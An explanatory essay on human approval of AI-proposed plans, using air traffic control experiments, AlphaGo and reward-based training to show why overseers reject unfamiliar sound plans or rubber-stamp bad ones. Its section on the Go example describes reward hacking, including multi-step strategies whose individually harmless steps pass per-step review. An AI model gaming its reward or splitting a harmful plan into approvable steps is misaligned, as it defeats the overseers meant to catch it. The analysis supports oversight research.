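# Why human overseers resist or rubber-stamp AI plans built from unfamiliar methods

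## Approval decisions and plans whose method the reviewer does not know

Human oversight of an AI system often means that a person must approve what the system proposes before it happens. In air traffic control, for example, Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, develops software agents that propose clearances, which are instructions to an aircraft to change its heading or level. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers watch one of these agents, Hawk, run a simulated sector while they said aloud what they thought of it. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft with the call sign AKK8, a practice called vectoring. The controllers would have put it back on its own navigation by then. Hawk is a fairly simple rule-based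 program, and the display marked the other aircraft it was taking into account, but the controllers were still baffled: "we don't understand why it's still being vectored".

They were only watching, but in a working version of the tool, the next heading for the aircraft AKK8 would appear on a controller's screen for her decision. She could approve it and pass it to the crew. She could also change it, perhaps to a smaller turn, or reject it and let AKK8 return to its route. If she needed someone with more time or authority to decide, she could escalate it. The aircraft would keep flying in the meantime, so delaying the decision also has drawbacks.

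### The two errors

The overseer, or reviewer, is the person who approves or rejects a plan. A plan can be anything submitted for approval, from a single aircraft heading to a list of forty steps. It is sound if it would do its job within the limits that apply, such as the minimum separation between aircraft of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A reviewer makes a wrongful rejection by turning down a sound plan and a wrongful approval by passing an unsound one.

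Rubber-stamping means approving a plan without an examination that could have led to a rejection. The term describes how the overseer decided, so it applies even when the approved plan is sound. An overseer who examines a bad plan carefully and still approves it has made an error but has not rubber-stamped the plan.

An approval rate reveals little about how often reviewers reject sound plans or approve bad ones. Suppose that 90 plans in 100 are sound and a reviewer approves 90. She may have rejected all ten bad plans, or she may have approved them and rejected ten sound ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which plans were sound, which is often hard outside an experiment.

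A wrongful approval sometimes leads to an incident that somebody investigates. After a wrongful rejection, the overseer does something else that usually works well enough, and nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have done. Overseers who reject too many plans therefore probably learn less from their mistakes than overseers who approve too many.

### Strange, hidden and wrong

"I don't understand this plan" can mean several things, and the Bluebird sessions contain most of them.

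In the AKK8 case, the result was unfamiliar because the controllers would have chosen a different instruction. In the same sessions, they also encountered unfamiliar reasoning. Hawk marked a flight called TomJet as relevant traffic because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers understood this reason but thought it silly, since the catch-up speed was 12 knots, at which closing a gap by 5 nautical miles takes 25 minutes. Reasoning that an overseer would never have used can still lead to the instruction she would have given, and two controllers who reason alike can choose different turns.

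Hidden reasoning is a separate problem from an unfamiliar method. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), which describes another agent in the Bluebird environment, proposes a working display that shows controllers the planned trajectories and the clearances ready for them to issue. It shows the agent's reasons only if the controller asks for them. The designers want controllers to check that the trajectories keep aircraft apart without being overloaded by the logic behind the choice, but they have not yet tested the display's effectiveness with controllers. A controller could see exactly the clearance she had in mind and still not know how the agent arrived at it. A recommendation is untraceable when the overseer cannot follow its reasons from the result back to the evidence.

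A plan can look ordinary and still be wrong, because it would bring two aircraft too close together or otherwise fail at its purpose. For example, a plan for a routine left turn may fail to account for the aircraft behind. The reviewer would still find its result and reasoning familiar, and its author may have explained it in full.

In the summary of *Strategic Conformance* (2017), a doctoral thesis on air traffic controllers, Westin writes that operators may struggle to understand an automated system because they cannot see its reasoning, but also because it reasons differently from them. A better display can show them the reasoning, but it does not remove the difference and may make it more obvious, as it did with TomJet. Westin found that controllers accepted a colleague's contrasting but safe solution less often than a replay of their own, so unfamiliarity can reduce support for a plan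 even when the plan is workable. Procter and colleagues likewise concluded that an agent's behaviour can be transparent and safe and still fail to earn trust if it falls short of what controllers regard as good controlling.

The controllers called the handling of AKK8 "over controlling", which is a complaint about workmanship more than about safety. Whether rejecting the plan would have been an error depends on what counts as sound. A controller who rejects the extra heading may be turning down a sound plan if soundness means only that aircraft stay apart, but she is doing her job if it also means not giving crews needless instructions.

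In experiments on approval, adding an explanation changes how much of the reasoning reviewers can see, and inserting a false recommendation changes whether the plan is right. Neither change directly tests how reviewers treat a sound plan that reaches its goal by an unfamiliar method, meaning one they would not have used and do not recognise.

### Why AI systems produce strange plans

Whether a reviewer recognises an AI system's method depends a good deal on what the system's training rewards. Some systems learn by imitation, with training adjusting their output until it matches what people did in the same situation. AlphaGo, the program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go, began this way. Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* that his team trained its neural networks on 30 million moves from expert games, until they could predict the human player's move 57 per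 cent of the time. A program that stopped there would mostly play moves that an expert recognises, but its training would do little to make it play better than the experts it copied.

DeepMind wanted to beat the best players, so the next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results. AlphaGo played thousands of games against itself, and the training strengthened whatever had led to wins. The reward did not depend on whether a person would have thought of the move. During a match, the program also searched through possible continuations and chose moves for their probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would give up points that a human player would have taken if doing so made a narrow win slightly safer, and such moves can look slack to a professional. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play.

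The same change of method has reached large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued that copying human reasoning limits a model's performance and keeps it from finding better, non-human ways to reason. The company trained a version called R1-Zero without the usual stage of learning from worked examples. Software rewarded correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and the use of a set layout, but did not score the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

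The written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. Mixing languages made the reasoning harder to read, but it is not evidence that the underlying mathematics was strange. Still, the example shows that qualities human readers care about can suffer when the reward leaves them out, and that restoring them can reduce performance.

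An agent can produce strange plans without learning. Hawk runs on rules, yet it produced the puzzle of AKK8. Falcon, the other agent in the Bluebird sessions, searches for the best joint set of plans for an aircraft and all the traffic relevant to it. One controller saw the advantage of having complete plans on the screen but found them "a lot to interpret". Any search that scores only results can arrive at plans people do not usually consider, and a wider search includes more of them.

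### Move 37

The best-known strange move by an AI system is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo put a stone where the expert audience did not expect one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one of them said he thought he was seeing an original move, and double-checked his screens in case there had been an error. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be just where AlphaGo needed it to win. In its account of the match that month, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

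If the commentators had held a veto, rejecting the move would have been a reasonable mistake. Most of what they knew about Go counted against it, and they could not have read a hundred moves ahead to see that it would work. But they had no veto, so the episode is evidence only of what experts thought when they first saw a strong and unfamiliar move. People who had a decision to make, and time to ask questions, might have behaved differently.

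Move 37 is also a single example, remembered because it worked. In game four, Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, according to Google's diary of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances didn't help reveal the mistake at that point, because it was still about 70 per cent and collapsed only around move 87. Lee went on to win. In game five, a commentator thought that AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake. According to Google's diary entry for that day, an early move that looked like a mistake "could have been a creative and effective new move". Professionals who later analysed the game judged that move 48 and those following it had needlessly lost ground. Within a week of underrating move 37 because it was strange, observers were giving a weak move the benefit of the doubt, quite possibly because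 move 37 had worked.

Google estimated that Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as AlphaGo's move 37. A plan is strange when it differs from what people expect, and both people and machines can produce one.

The rules of Go define winning exactly, but most approval decisions have no such exact measure of success. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, that this limits how far the Go example applies. If the reward captures the goal perfectly, a baffling move with a high score is probably a good move. If the reward is only an approximation, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be a good one that people had never discovered. It may also be a bad one that scored well because it led to situations in which the measure no longer tracked what the designers wanted, which is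 called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues add that we cannot generally assume people will notice they are in this position or be able to tell which explanation is true.

Most plans that come up for approval, such as a treatment plan or a change to a company's software, have no final score that everyone accepts. An overseer reviews them partly because the available measures of success are incomplete.

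### Where approval happens

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and most developers of AI products recommend some version of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Approval is a narrower mechanism in which the system stops and waits for a person to decide. The difficulty of that decision depends on what the person is reviewing.

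The simplest case is a single recommendation, such as a drug dose or one clearance. The overseer can often work out her own answer and compare the two. She then knows whether they differ, but not which is better.

A whole plan shows a reviewer more than a single step does. Falcon's display shows each aircraft's intended path, and a software agent may list its steps before starting. An odd step can make sense in light of a later one, as AlphaGo's move 37 eventually did, and a reviewer who sees the full sequence may spot the connection. But changing part of a plan is riskier than it looks. Falcon fits the paths of several aircraft to one another, so a controller who alters one heading may undo the reasons for the others.

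An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one, often by using tools such as a web browser or command line. Many agents now ask the user to approve certain steps individually before taking them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is then both customer and overseer, because she wants the task done and is also supposed to check how it gets done.

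Each request shows the reviewer one step, and steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Copying customer records to a temporary folder is routine, and so is making a temporary folder public, but doing both to the same folder exposes the records. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high score and none is enough by itself. A reviewer who judges each step correctly on its own can still approve such a strategy.

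The remaining approval point, which is less obvious, occurs during training. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer uses their judgements as a reward, so their approval affects what the model later proposes to everybody. Ordinary approval is hard to separate from this, because developers can also train on the choices people make while supervising an agent. An overseer who clicks "approve" just to move on may therefore influence how the next version of the system behaves.

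## How much a strange method should count against a plan

A reviewer who does not recognise a plan's method has some reason to doubt the plan. How much that doubt should weigh depends on what she gains or loses by approving, and on how often strange plans turn out to be unsound.

### The approval threshold

Let B be the benefit of approving a sound plan and C the cost of approving an unsound one, each measured against what would happen if the reviewer rejected it. If p is the probability that the plan is sound, approving it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, while rejecting it is worth zero. Approval is therefore the better choice when

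p > C / (B + C)

If an unsound plan would do four times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the good (B) is 1 and the harm (C) is 4. The reviewer should approve the plan only if the probability that it is sound is above 0.8. If the harm and the good are equal, a probability above 0.5 is enough.

A controller who rejects an agent's heading will give a different one, so B is only how much better the agent's heading is than hers. If her usual method works nearly as well, B is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so she has good reason to reject an odd plan even if most odd plans are sound. If her usual method works poorly, B is larger and the threshold is lower.

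Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, scored both kinds of error in a simulated air traffic task. Twenty-four volunteers judged whether pairs of aircraft would come too close, with advice from a program that was right 90 per cent of the time. Volunteers earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting right advice and lost nine for accepting wrong advice. Accepting right advice was thus two points better than rejecting it, and accepting wrong advice was ten points worse, so accepting was the better choice only if the advice had more than a 10/12, or about 0.83, chance of being right. The program's accuracy exceeded that threshold, but a volunteer who accepted all its advice would have finished with zero points, so she had to look at the aircraft to earn any.

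The volunteers answered correctly 94 per cent of the time when the advice was right, 73 per cent when it was wrong, and 89 per cent on matching trials without advice. Overall, the advice raised their accuracy to about 92 per cent. With mistakes weighted as above, however, they would score about 62 points per 100 trials with advice and about 69 without it, because the advice led to fewer mistakes but more of the heavily weighted kind. The researchers had told them that accepting wrong advice was a substantially worse mistake, but not how much worse. The advice was sometimes wrong but never strange, so the result is about how people handle ordinary errors.

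### A thousand plans

Suppose that an AI system submits 1,000 plans, of which 900 are sound. The reviewer finds 20 per cent of the sound plans strange, and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. That gives 240 strange plans, of which 180 are sound, so a strange plan is sound with probability 180/240, or 0.75. With B at 1 and C at 4, the threshold for approval is 0.8, so she should reject a strange plan. An ordinary-looking plan is sound with probability 720/760, or about 0.95, so she should approve it.

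Approving all 1,000 plans would be worth 900 − 400 = 500. Rejecting the strange ones raises this to 560, even though the reviewer turns down 180 sound plans and passes 40 unsound ones. A wrongful rejection may therefore result from a good policy. Strickland and colleagues similarly note that someone who always follows advice from a program more reliable than she is will sometimes make an error as a result, but may still be using the program as well as anyone could.

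Suppose the developer replaces the system with a better planner, perhaps one trained by reinforcement learning. Its sound plans achieve more, but 60 per cent of them look strange. Assume that 900 of its 1,000 plans are sound, as before, and that B and C are unchanged. The reviewer then sees 600 strange plans, of which 540 are sound. A strange plan therefore has a 0.90 probability of being sound, the same as any other plan, so strangeness now carries no information about soundness.

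If the reviewer keeps rejecting strange plans, she approves only 400, of which 360 are sound, and the total value is 200. Approving everything would still be worth 500. Her habit raised the total by 60 with the old planner but lowers it by 300 with the new one, although she is no worse at spotting strange plans than before.

A much smaller change than this would make the habit wrong. Strange plans reach the 0.8 threshold once about 27 per cent of sound plans look strange, up from 20. Strangeness justifies rejection here only if it is more than 2.25 times as common among unsound plans as among sound ones. That figure is the odds that a plan is sound, 9 to 1, divided by the ratio of C to B, which is 4. Strangeness was three times as common among unsound plans with the old planner, and it is equally common in both groups with the new one.

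The reviewer can also look more closely before deciding. With the old planner, a perfect check on a strange plan would be worth 0.75 on average, because she would otherwise have rejected the plan and lost the benefit if it was sound. A perfect check on an ordinary-looking plan would be worth about 0.21, the expected harm it would prevent. Strangeness is therefore more useful for deciding which plans to check closely than for deciding which to reject.

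### Distrust and better checking

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to give one answer or the other. Here the reviewer is trying to detect unsound plans. Her hit rate is the share of unsound plans she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans she rejects. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and her decision criterion, c, are

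d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A d′ of zero means she rejects sound and unsound plans equally often. A negative c means she leans towards rejection. Some studies count accepting good advice as the hit, which leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c.

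The table applies these formulas to the 1,000 plans.

| Reviewer | Unsound plans rejected (of 100) | Sound plans rejected (of 900) | d′ | c | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects strange plans, old planner | 60 | 180 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 560 |
| Becomes more distrustful, old planner | 80 | 360 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 460 |
| Checks better, old planner | 80 | 180 | 1.7 | 0 | 640 |
| Rejects strange plans, new planner | 60 | 540 | 0 | −0.3 | 200 |

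The distrustful reviewer has started to reject plans that are only slightly odd. She stops 20 more unsound plans, but also 180 more sound ones. This is a shift in her criterion, with no change in her d′. The reviewer who checks better stops the same 20 plans without rejecting any more sound ones, because she has found some way to tell sound plans from unsound ones. Someone who counted only the unsound plans each reviewer stopped would rate the two equally.

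More distrust is sometimes justified. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best criterion from the frequency of the thing to be detected, the detector's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits. If unsound plans became more common or more harmful, the best criterion would shift towards rejecting plans.

People's criterion can shift without their sensitivity (d′) measurably changing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. People with recommendations needed less evidence before they answered that a theme was present, but neither their accuracy nor their d′ differed significantly from that of people working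 alone. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but not a different criterion. The shift was a response to the AI's recommendations, and the experiment did not vary how familiar the AI's method was.

The criterion can also move towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in language models acting as reviewers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, and they could always see the evidence of any breach. Each recommendation came with an account of its method, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. As the accounts grew longer, however, wrongful rejections rose from 58 to 96 per cent in the most susceptible model, while two of the five models barely changed. The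 experiment varied detail, not strangeness, and people may not react as these models did.

### Measuring reliance on advice

When advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence by the weight on advice. This is the distance a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. Suppose a controller plans to turn an aircraft by 10 degrees, the agent proposes 30, and she settles on 15. She has moved 5 degrees out of 20, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

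If her errors and the agent's are independent and equally large, the best weight on the agent's estimate is one half, and it rises if the agent is more accurate than she is. The measure does not show whether she was right to move toward the agent's estimate in a particular case. Many plans also have no halfway point. For example, if her route passes north of a storm and the agent's passes south, a route between them goes through the storm.

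Measures of appropriate reliance depend on whether the advice was right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which a person switches to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where her first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

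In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Those who saw no explanations switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as to right advice. They mostly stuck to their first answers, and the quality of the advice made little difference, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

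Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar reluctance to switch in *Beyond AI advice*, which pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right in 77 per cent of cases overall. In 21 per cent of cases they correctly contradicted the person's first answer, and in 13 per cent they contradicted it wrongly. Disagreement therefore lowered the chance that the AI was right from 77 to about 62 per cent, so it was evidence against the AI, much as strangeness was with the old planner.

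If both errors are equally bad, a 62 per cent chance that the machine is right is still enough to justify switching. People switched in only 34 per cent of the cases where the machine was right, and kept their answer in 80 per cent of those where it was wrong. On these figures, they ended up right in about half of all disagreements and would have done better by switching every time. A missed cancer and a needless biopsy are not equally bad, so a threshold that treats them as equal is only a rough guide for the medical cases. People in these studies were also responding to an answer that contradicted their own, which is different from responding to an unfamiliar method.

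*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Roughly speaking, a better criterion would reduce the reliance loss and a higher d′ would reduce the discrimination loss.

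Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test, with an AI system's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the system less would have helped very little.

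Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices.

### What an approval rate leaves out

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a person chooses between two answers, how often they agree with the machine reveals little about how accurate their decisions are. If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time and the person follows it 70 per cent of the time, the final answers can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent correct. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the expected figure is 58 per cent, lower than the 70 per cent the machine would achieve alone.

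The same is true of the 1,000 plans. A reviewer who rejects the old planner's 240 strange plans and one who rejects 240 plans at random both approve 76 per cent. The first reviewer's approvals are worth 560, and the second's are worth 380.

A very high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If 97 per cent of an agent's requests are sound, a reviewer who approves 97 per cent may have rejected only the 3 per cent that were unsound. Her hit rate, the share of unsound requests she rejects, would show whether she did, but only 30 in every 1,000 requests are available to measure it. Even a d′ of zero, which means she cannot tell sound requests from unsound ones, would not prove rubber-stamping, because she may examine every request carefully and still be unable to see what is wrong.

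### When nobody knows the rates

Reviewers rarely have the numbers that these calculations need. A doctor or controller does not know what share of sound plans would look strange to her, and she may disagree with her colleagues about how much harm a wrong decision would do. The answer will also vary by reviewer, since a method that one controller finds strange may be another's usual practice.

She can sometimes decide with less information. In the example, she only needs to know whether strangeness is more than 2.25 times as common among unsound plans as among sound ones. The number of strange plans can help her work this out, and she can count them without knowing how any of them turned out. When the new planner arrives, strange plans rise from 240 to 600 in every 1,000. If she is confident that no more than 100 plans in 1,000 are unsound, at least 500 of the 600 strange plans must be sound,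 or 83 per cent, which is above the threshold.

That reasoning fails if the new planner also produces more unsound plans. The rise in strange plans could come from reward hacking instead of better methods, and the reviewer cannot tell which from the old failure rate. She also cannot learn this from experience if she rejects every strange plan.

An organisation can measure some of these rates directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether human oversight meets the European Union's AI Act. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run a trial in which overseers work with the system for a set period, and record whether they detect its errors and override it correctly. Only the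 trial would yield a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But it is expensive, and its results may not hold in another workplace or after an update to the system. An update may also change how many of the sound plans look strange.

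## Control-room operators who reject solutions unlike their own

Westin found that controllers prefer their own solutions to a colleague's. The experiment comes close to directly testing how overseers treat a workable plan they would not have chosen. Later experiments added advice that a machine had generated itself.

### Comparing an advisory with a solution already in mind

Two aircraft are in conflict when their current courses would bring them closer than the minimum separation. The controller can resolve the conflict by changing the heading, altitude or speed of one or both aircraft. A support system may show her a recommended action, called an advisory.

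Suppose one aircraft is flying north and another west, at the same altitude and speed, and both will reach the same point at the same moment. The controller could turn the northbound aircraft right, so that it passes behind the other, or turn the westbound aircraft right, so that it passes in front. The westbound aircraft crosses first in both cases, but a different crew has to change course. The international rules of the air favour the first option, because they require the aircraft that has the other on its right to give way.

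She also has to choose when to act and how much room to leave. If each aircraft is 20 nautical miles from the crossing point, turning the northbound one by about 20 degrees keeps them 5 miles apart. The turn has to be about 41 degrees if she waits until each is 10 miles from the crossing point, or if she acts at 20 miles but wants to keep them 10 miles apart. Two controllers can therefore give very different instructions without either making a mistake.

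Westin proposed a model of how a controller compares an advisory with her own solution, based on controllers' behavior in his experiments. In this model, she notices a few features of the traffic and matches them against conflicts she remembers and the rules she works by. If the conflict is familiar, she quickly thinks of a solution; otherwise, she looks for more information. She then rejects an advisory that differs from her solution unless she thinks the advisory is better. Strategic conformance is Westin's term for how closely a machine's solution and apparent reasoning match the individual operator's.

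Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about a hypothetical AI system that recommends ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment. When they disagreed with the advice, they were more likely to reject it, because they trusted their own skills, thought the advice was worse or worried that the instruction would take too long to transmit. One controller said that "there is no room for creativity" in live operations, because it makes a team unpredictable, and preferred solutions that colleagues would readily accept. On this view, a controller may have a good reason to reject an unusual solution even if it would work.

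### The MUFASA experiment

Researchers on the European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports the results for 16 controllers, and Westin's thesis describes the experiment in more detail. All of the controllers came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, and three were trainees nearing the end of their training.

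The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict, with other aircraft as a distraction. The researchers made four versions of each scenario by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints, so that controllers would face the same conflict several times without recognising it.

Two weeks later, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which differed in the aircraft it moved, the type of instruction or the direction of the change. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. The researchers told them that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions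 they preferred. No controller reported recognising a replay of their own work.

They accepted 337 of the 512 advisories (66 per cent). The table compares their responses by whose solution it was and how busy the traffic was.

| | Accepted | Agreement, in standard deviations from average | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 75.0% | +0.23 | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | −0.23 | 5.9 seconds |
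| Busy traffic | 74.6% | +0.16 | 5.1 seconds |
| Quiet traffic | 57.0% | −0.16 | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers accepted their own solutions 18 percentage points more often than their colleagues', a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them a second faster.

Both kinds of advisory in the experiment were safe, appeared on the same display without explanation and supposedly came from the same machine, so error, opacity and distrust of machines cannot explain why controllers preferred their own solutions. But a colleague's solution is only mildly unfamiliar, because another controller at the same centre had thought of it. The experiment therefore does not show how people would react to a method that no controller uses.

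Controllers took 7.2 seconds on average to reject a colleague's solution and 5.0 seconds to accept one. The researchers had expected controllers to reject a very different solution quickly, because they would see at a glance that it was not what they wanted. Controllers may have considered the unfamiliar solution before rejecting it, or spent the extra time working out an alternative. Either explanation makes it unlikely that they dismissed it on sight.

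Heavy traffic raised acceptance about as much as replaying the controller's own solution did. Westin's thesis suggests that controllers short of time may not have examined the advisories fully, or that those in quiet traffic may have used the spare time to try alternatives. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included no unsafe advisories that a careless controller might have accepted.

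If a sound solution is one that keeps aircraft apart, all 175 rejections were wrongful. But the controllers could use their own solutions instead, and the experiment did not measure whether their solutions were worse. In terms of the approval threshold, accepting a colleague's solution may have had almost no benefit. The results are good evidence that controllers prefer their own solutions, but not that this preference made the traffic less safe or efficient.

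### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers also rejected many of their own solutions. Westin's thesis reports 64 rejections out of 256, or 25 per cent, while the page for TU Delft's follow-up project, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61, or 23.8 per cent. Controllers rejected 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions, but if they would have rejected 25 per cent of any advisories, only the other 18 percentage points are due to the solutions being unlike their own.

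One possible explanation is that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin tested this by examining the solutions they had produced by hand. He counted controllers as consistent if they solved a conflict the same way in at least three of four attempts.

Whether the controllers solved a conflict the same way each time depended on what counted as "the same way". In one conflict, 15 of the 16 controllers consistently had the same aircraft pass in front, but only nine were consistent about whether they instructed one aircraft or both. In another, only one controller was consistent down to the type and direction of the instruction. Across the four conflicts, controllers mostly aimed for a familiar arrangement of aircraft but varied in how they achieved it.

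A replay could therefore show a controller an instruction she gives only occasionally. She had also seen how her solution worked out the first time and might have thought of a better one since. If so, some of the "own" solutions were not what she would now do, and the experiment may have underestimated how much a true match raises acceptance. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that controllers vary enough to explain the rejections, but not that the controllers who varied most were those who rejected their own solutions.

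Another explanation is that controllers resist advice from anyone. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested this with five experienced Swedish controllers. Some advisories were labelled as coming from another controller and some as coming from automation. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20. The rejected one matched the style of the controller who rejected it and carried the automation label.

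Because the controllers accepted almost everything, the experiment could not show whether the source mattered. They showed no sign of a general resistance to advice, although five people are too few to rule one out. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, so the acceptance rate overstates how much these controllers agreed with the advice. One participant explained that they "had no reason to distrust them". Their traffic was heavier than in MUFASA and they had 30 seconds to respond, but nobody knows whether either difference explains why they accepted so much more.

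The same follow-up included nine Swedish trainees, who accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7 per cent), a difference of only two advisories. In a separate report on the trainees, *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) found no statistically significant effect of strategic conformance.

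That null result is weak evidence on whether the MUFASA effect is real. Treating the 36 decisions as independent gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, from 18 points in favour of colleagues' solutions to 40 points in favour of the trainees' own. Both zero and MUFASA's 18-point effect are well inside this range. Westin also suggests that trainees may not yet have developed strong preferences.

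### MAHALO and optimised advice

MUFASA only replayed human solutions. Its successor, MAHALO, also tested advice that a machine had worked out without copying controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), Westin, Borst and colleagues reported experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two from the analysis because of errors in their data.

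Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed patterns in that controller's own solutions. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but they had too little data and worked out the patterns themselves.
- Group advice came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on many controllers' solutions.
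- Optimised advice came from a system trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. It did not use the controllers' solutions.

The controllers returned four to six weeks later and received each kind of advice at three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, they saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The highest level added a written explanation, which included how far apart the system aimed to keep the aircraft. Controllers could accept the advice or alter it before carrying it out, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

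The results differed by country and by conflict. The table shows the target separation between aircraft in the optimised advice, and which advice controllers agreed with more.

| Experiment | Separation targeted by optimised advice | Advice with higher agreement | Advice with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference | No overall difference |
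| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers also changed the optimised advice the least. Their final solutions differed from its target separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for personal advice and 1.52 for group advice. The order was reversed in the first Swedish conflict, where the average change was 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice. Westin and colleagues do not give standardised effect sizes, so these differences of about a mile are the clearest guide to the size of the effects. MAHALO also has no figure comparable to MUFASA's 18-point gap, because it measured how much controllers altered the advice and only the Swedish version let them reject it.

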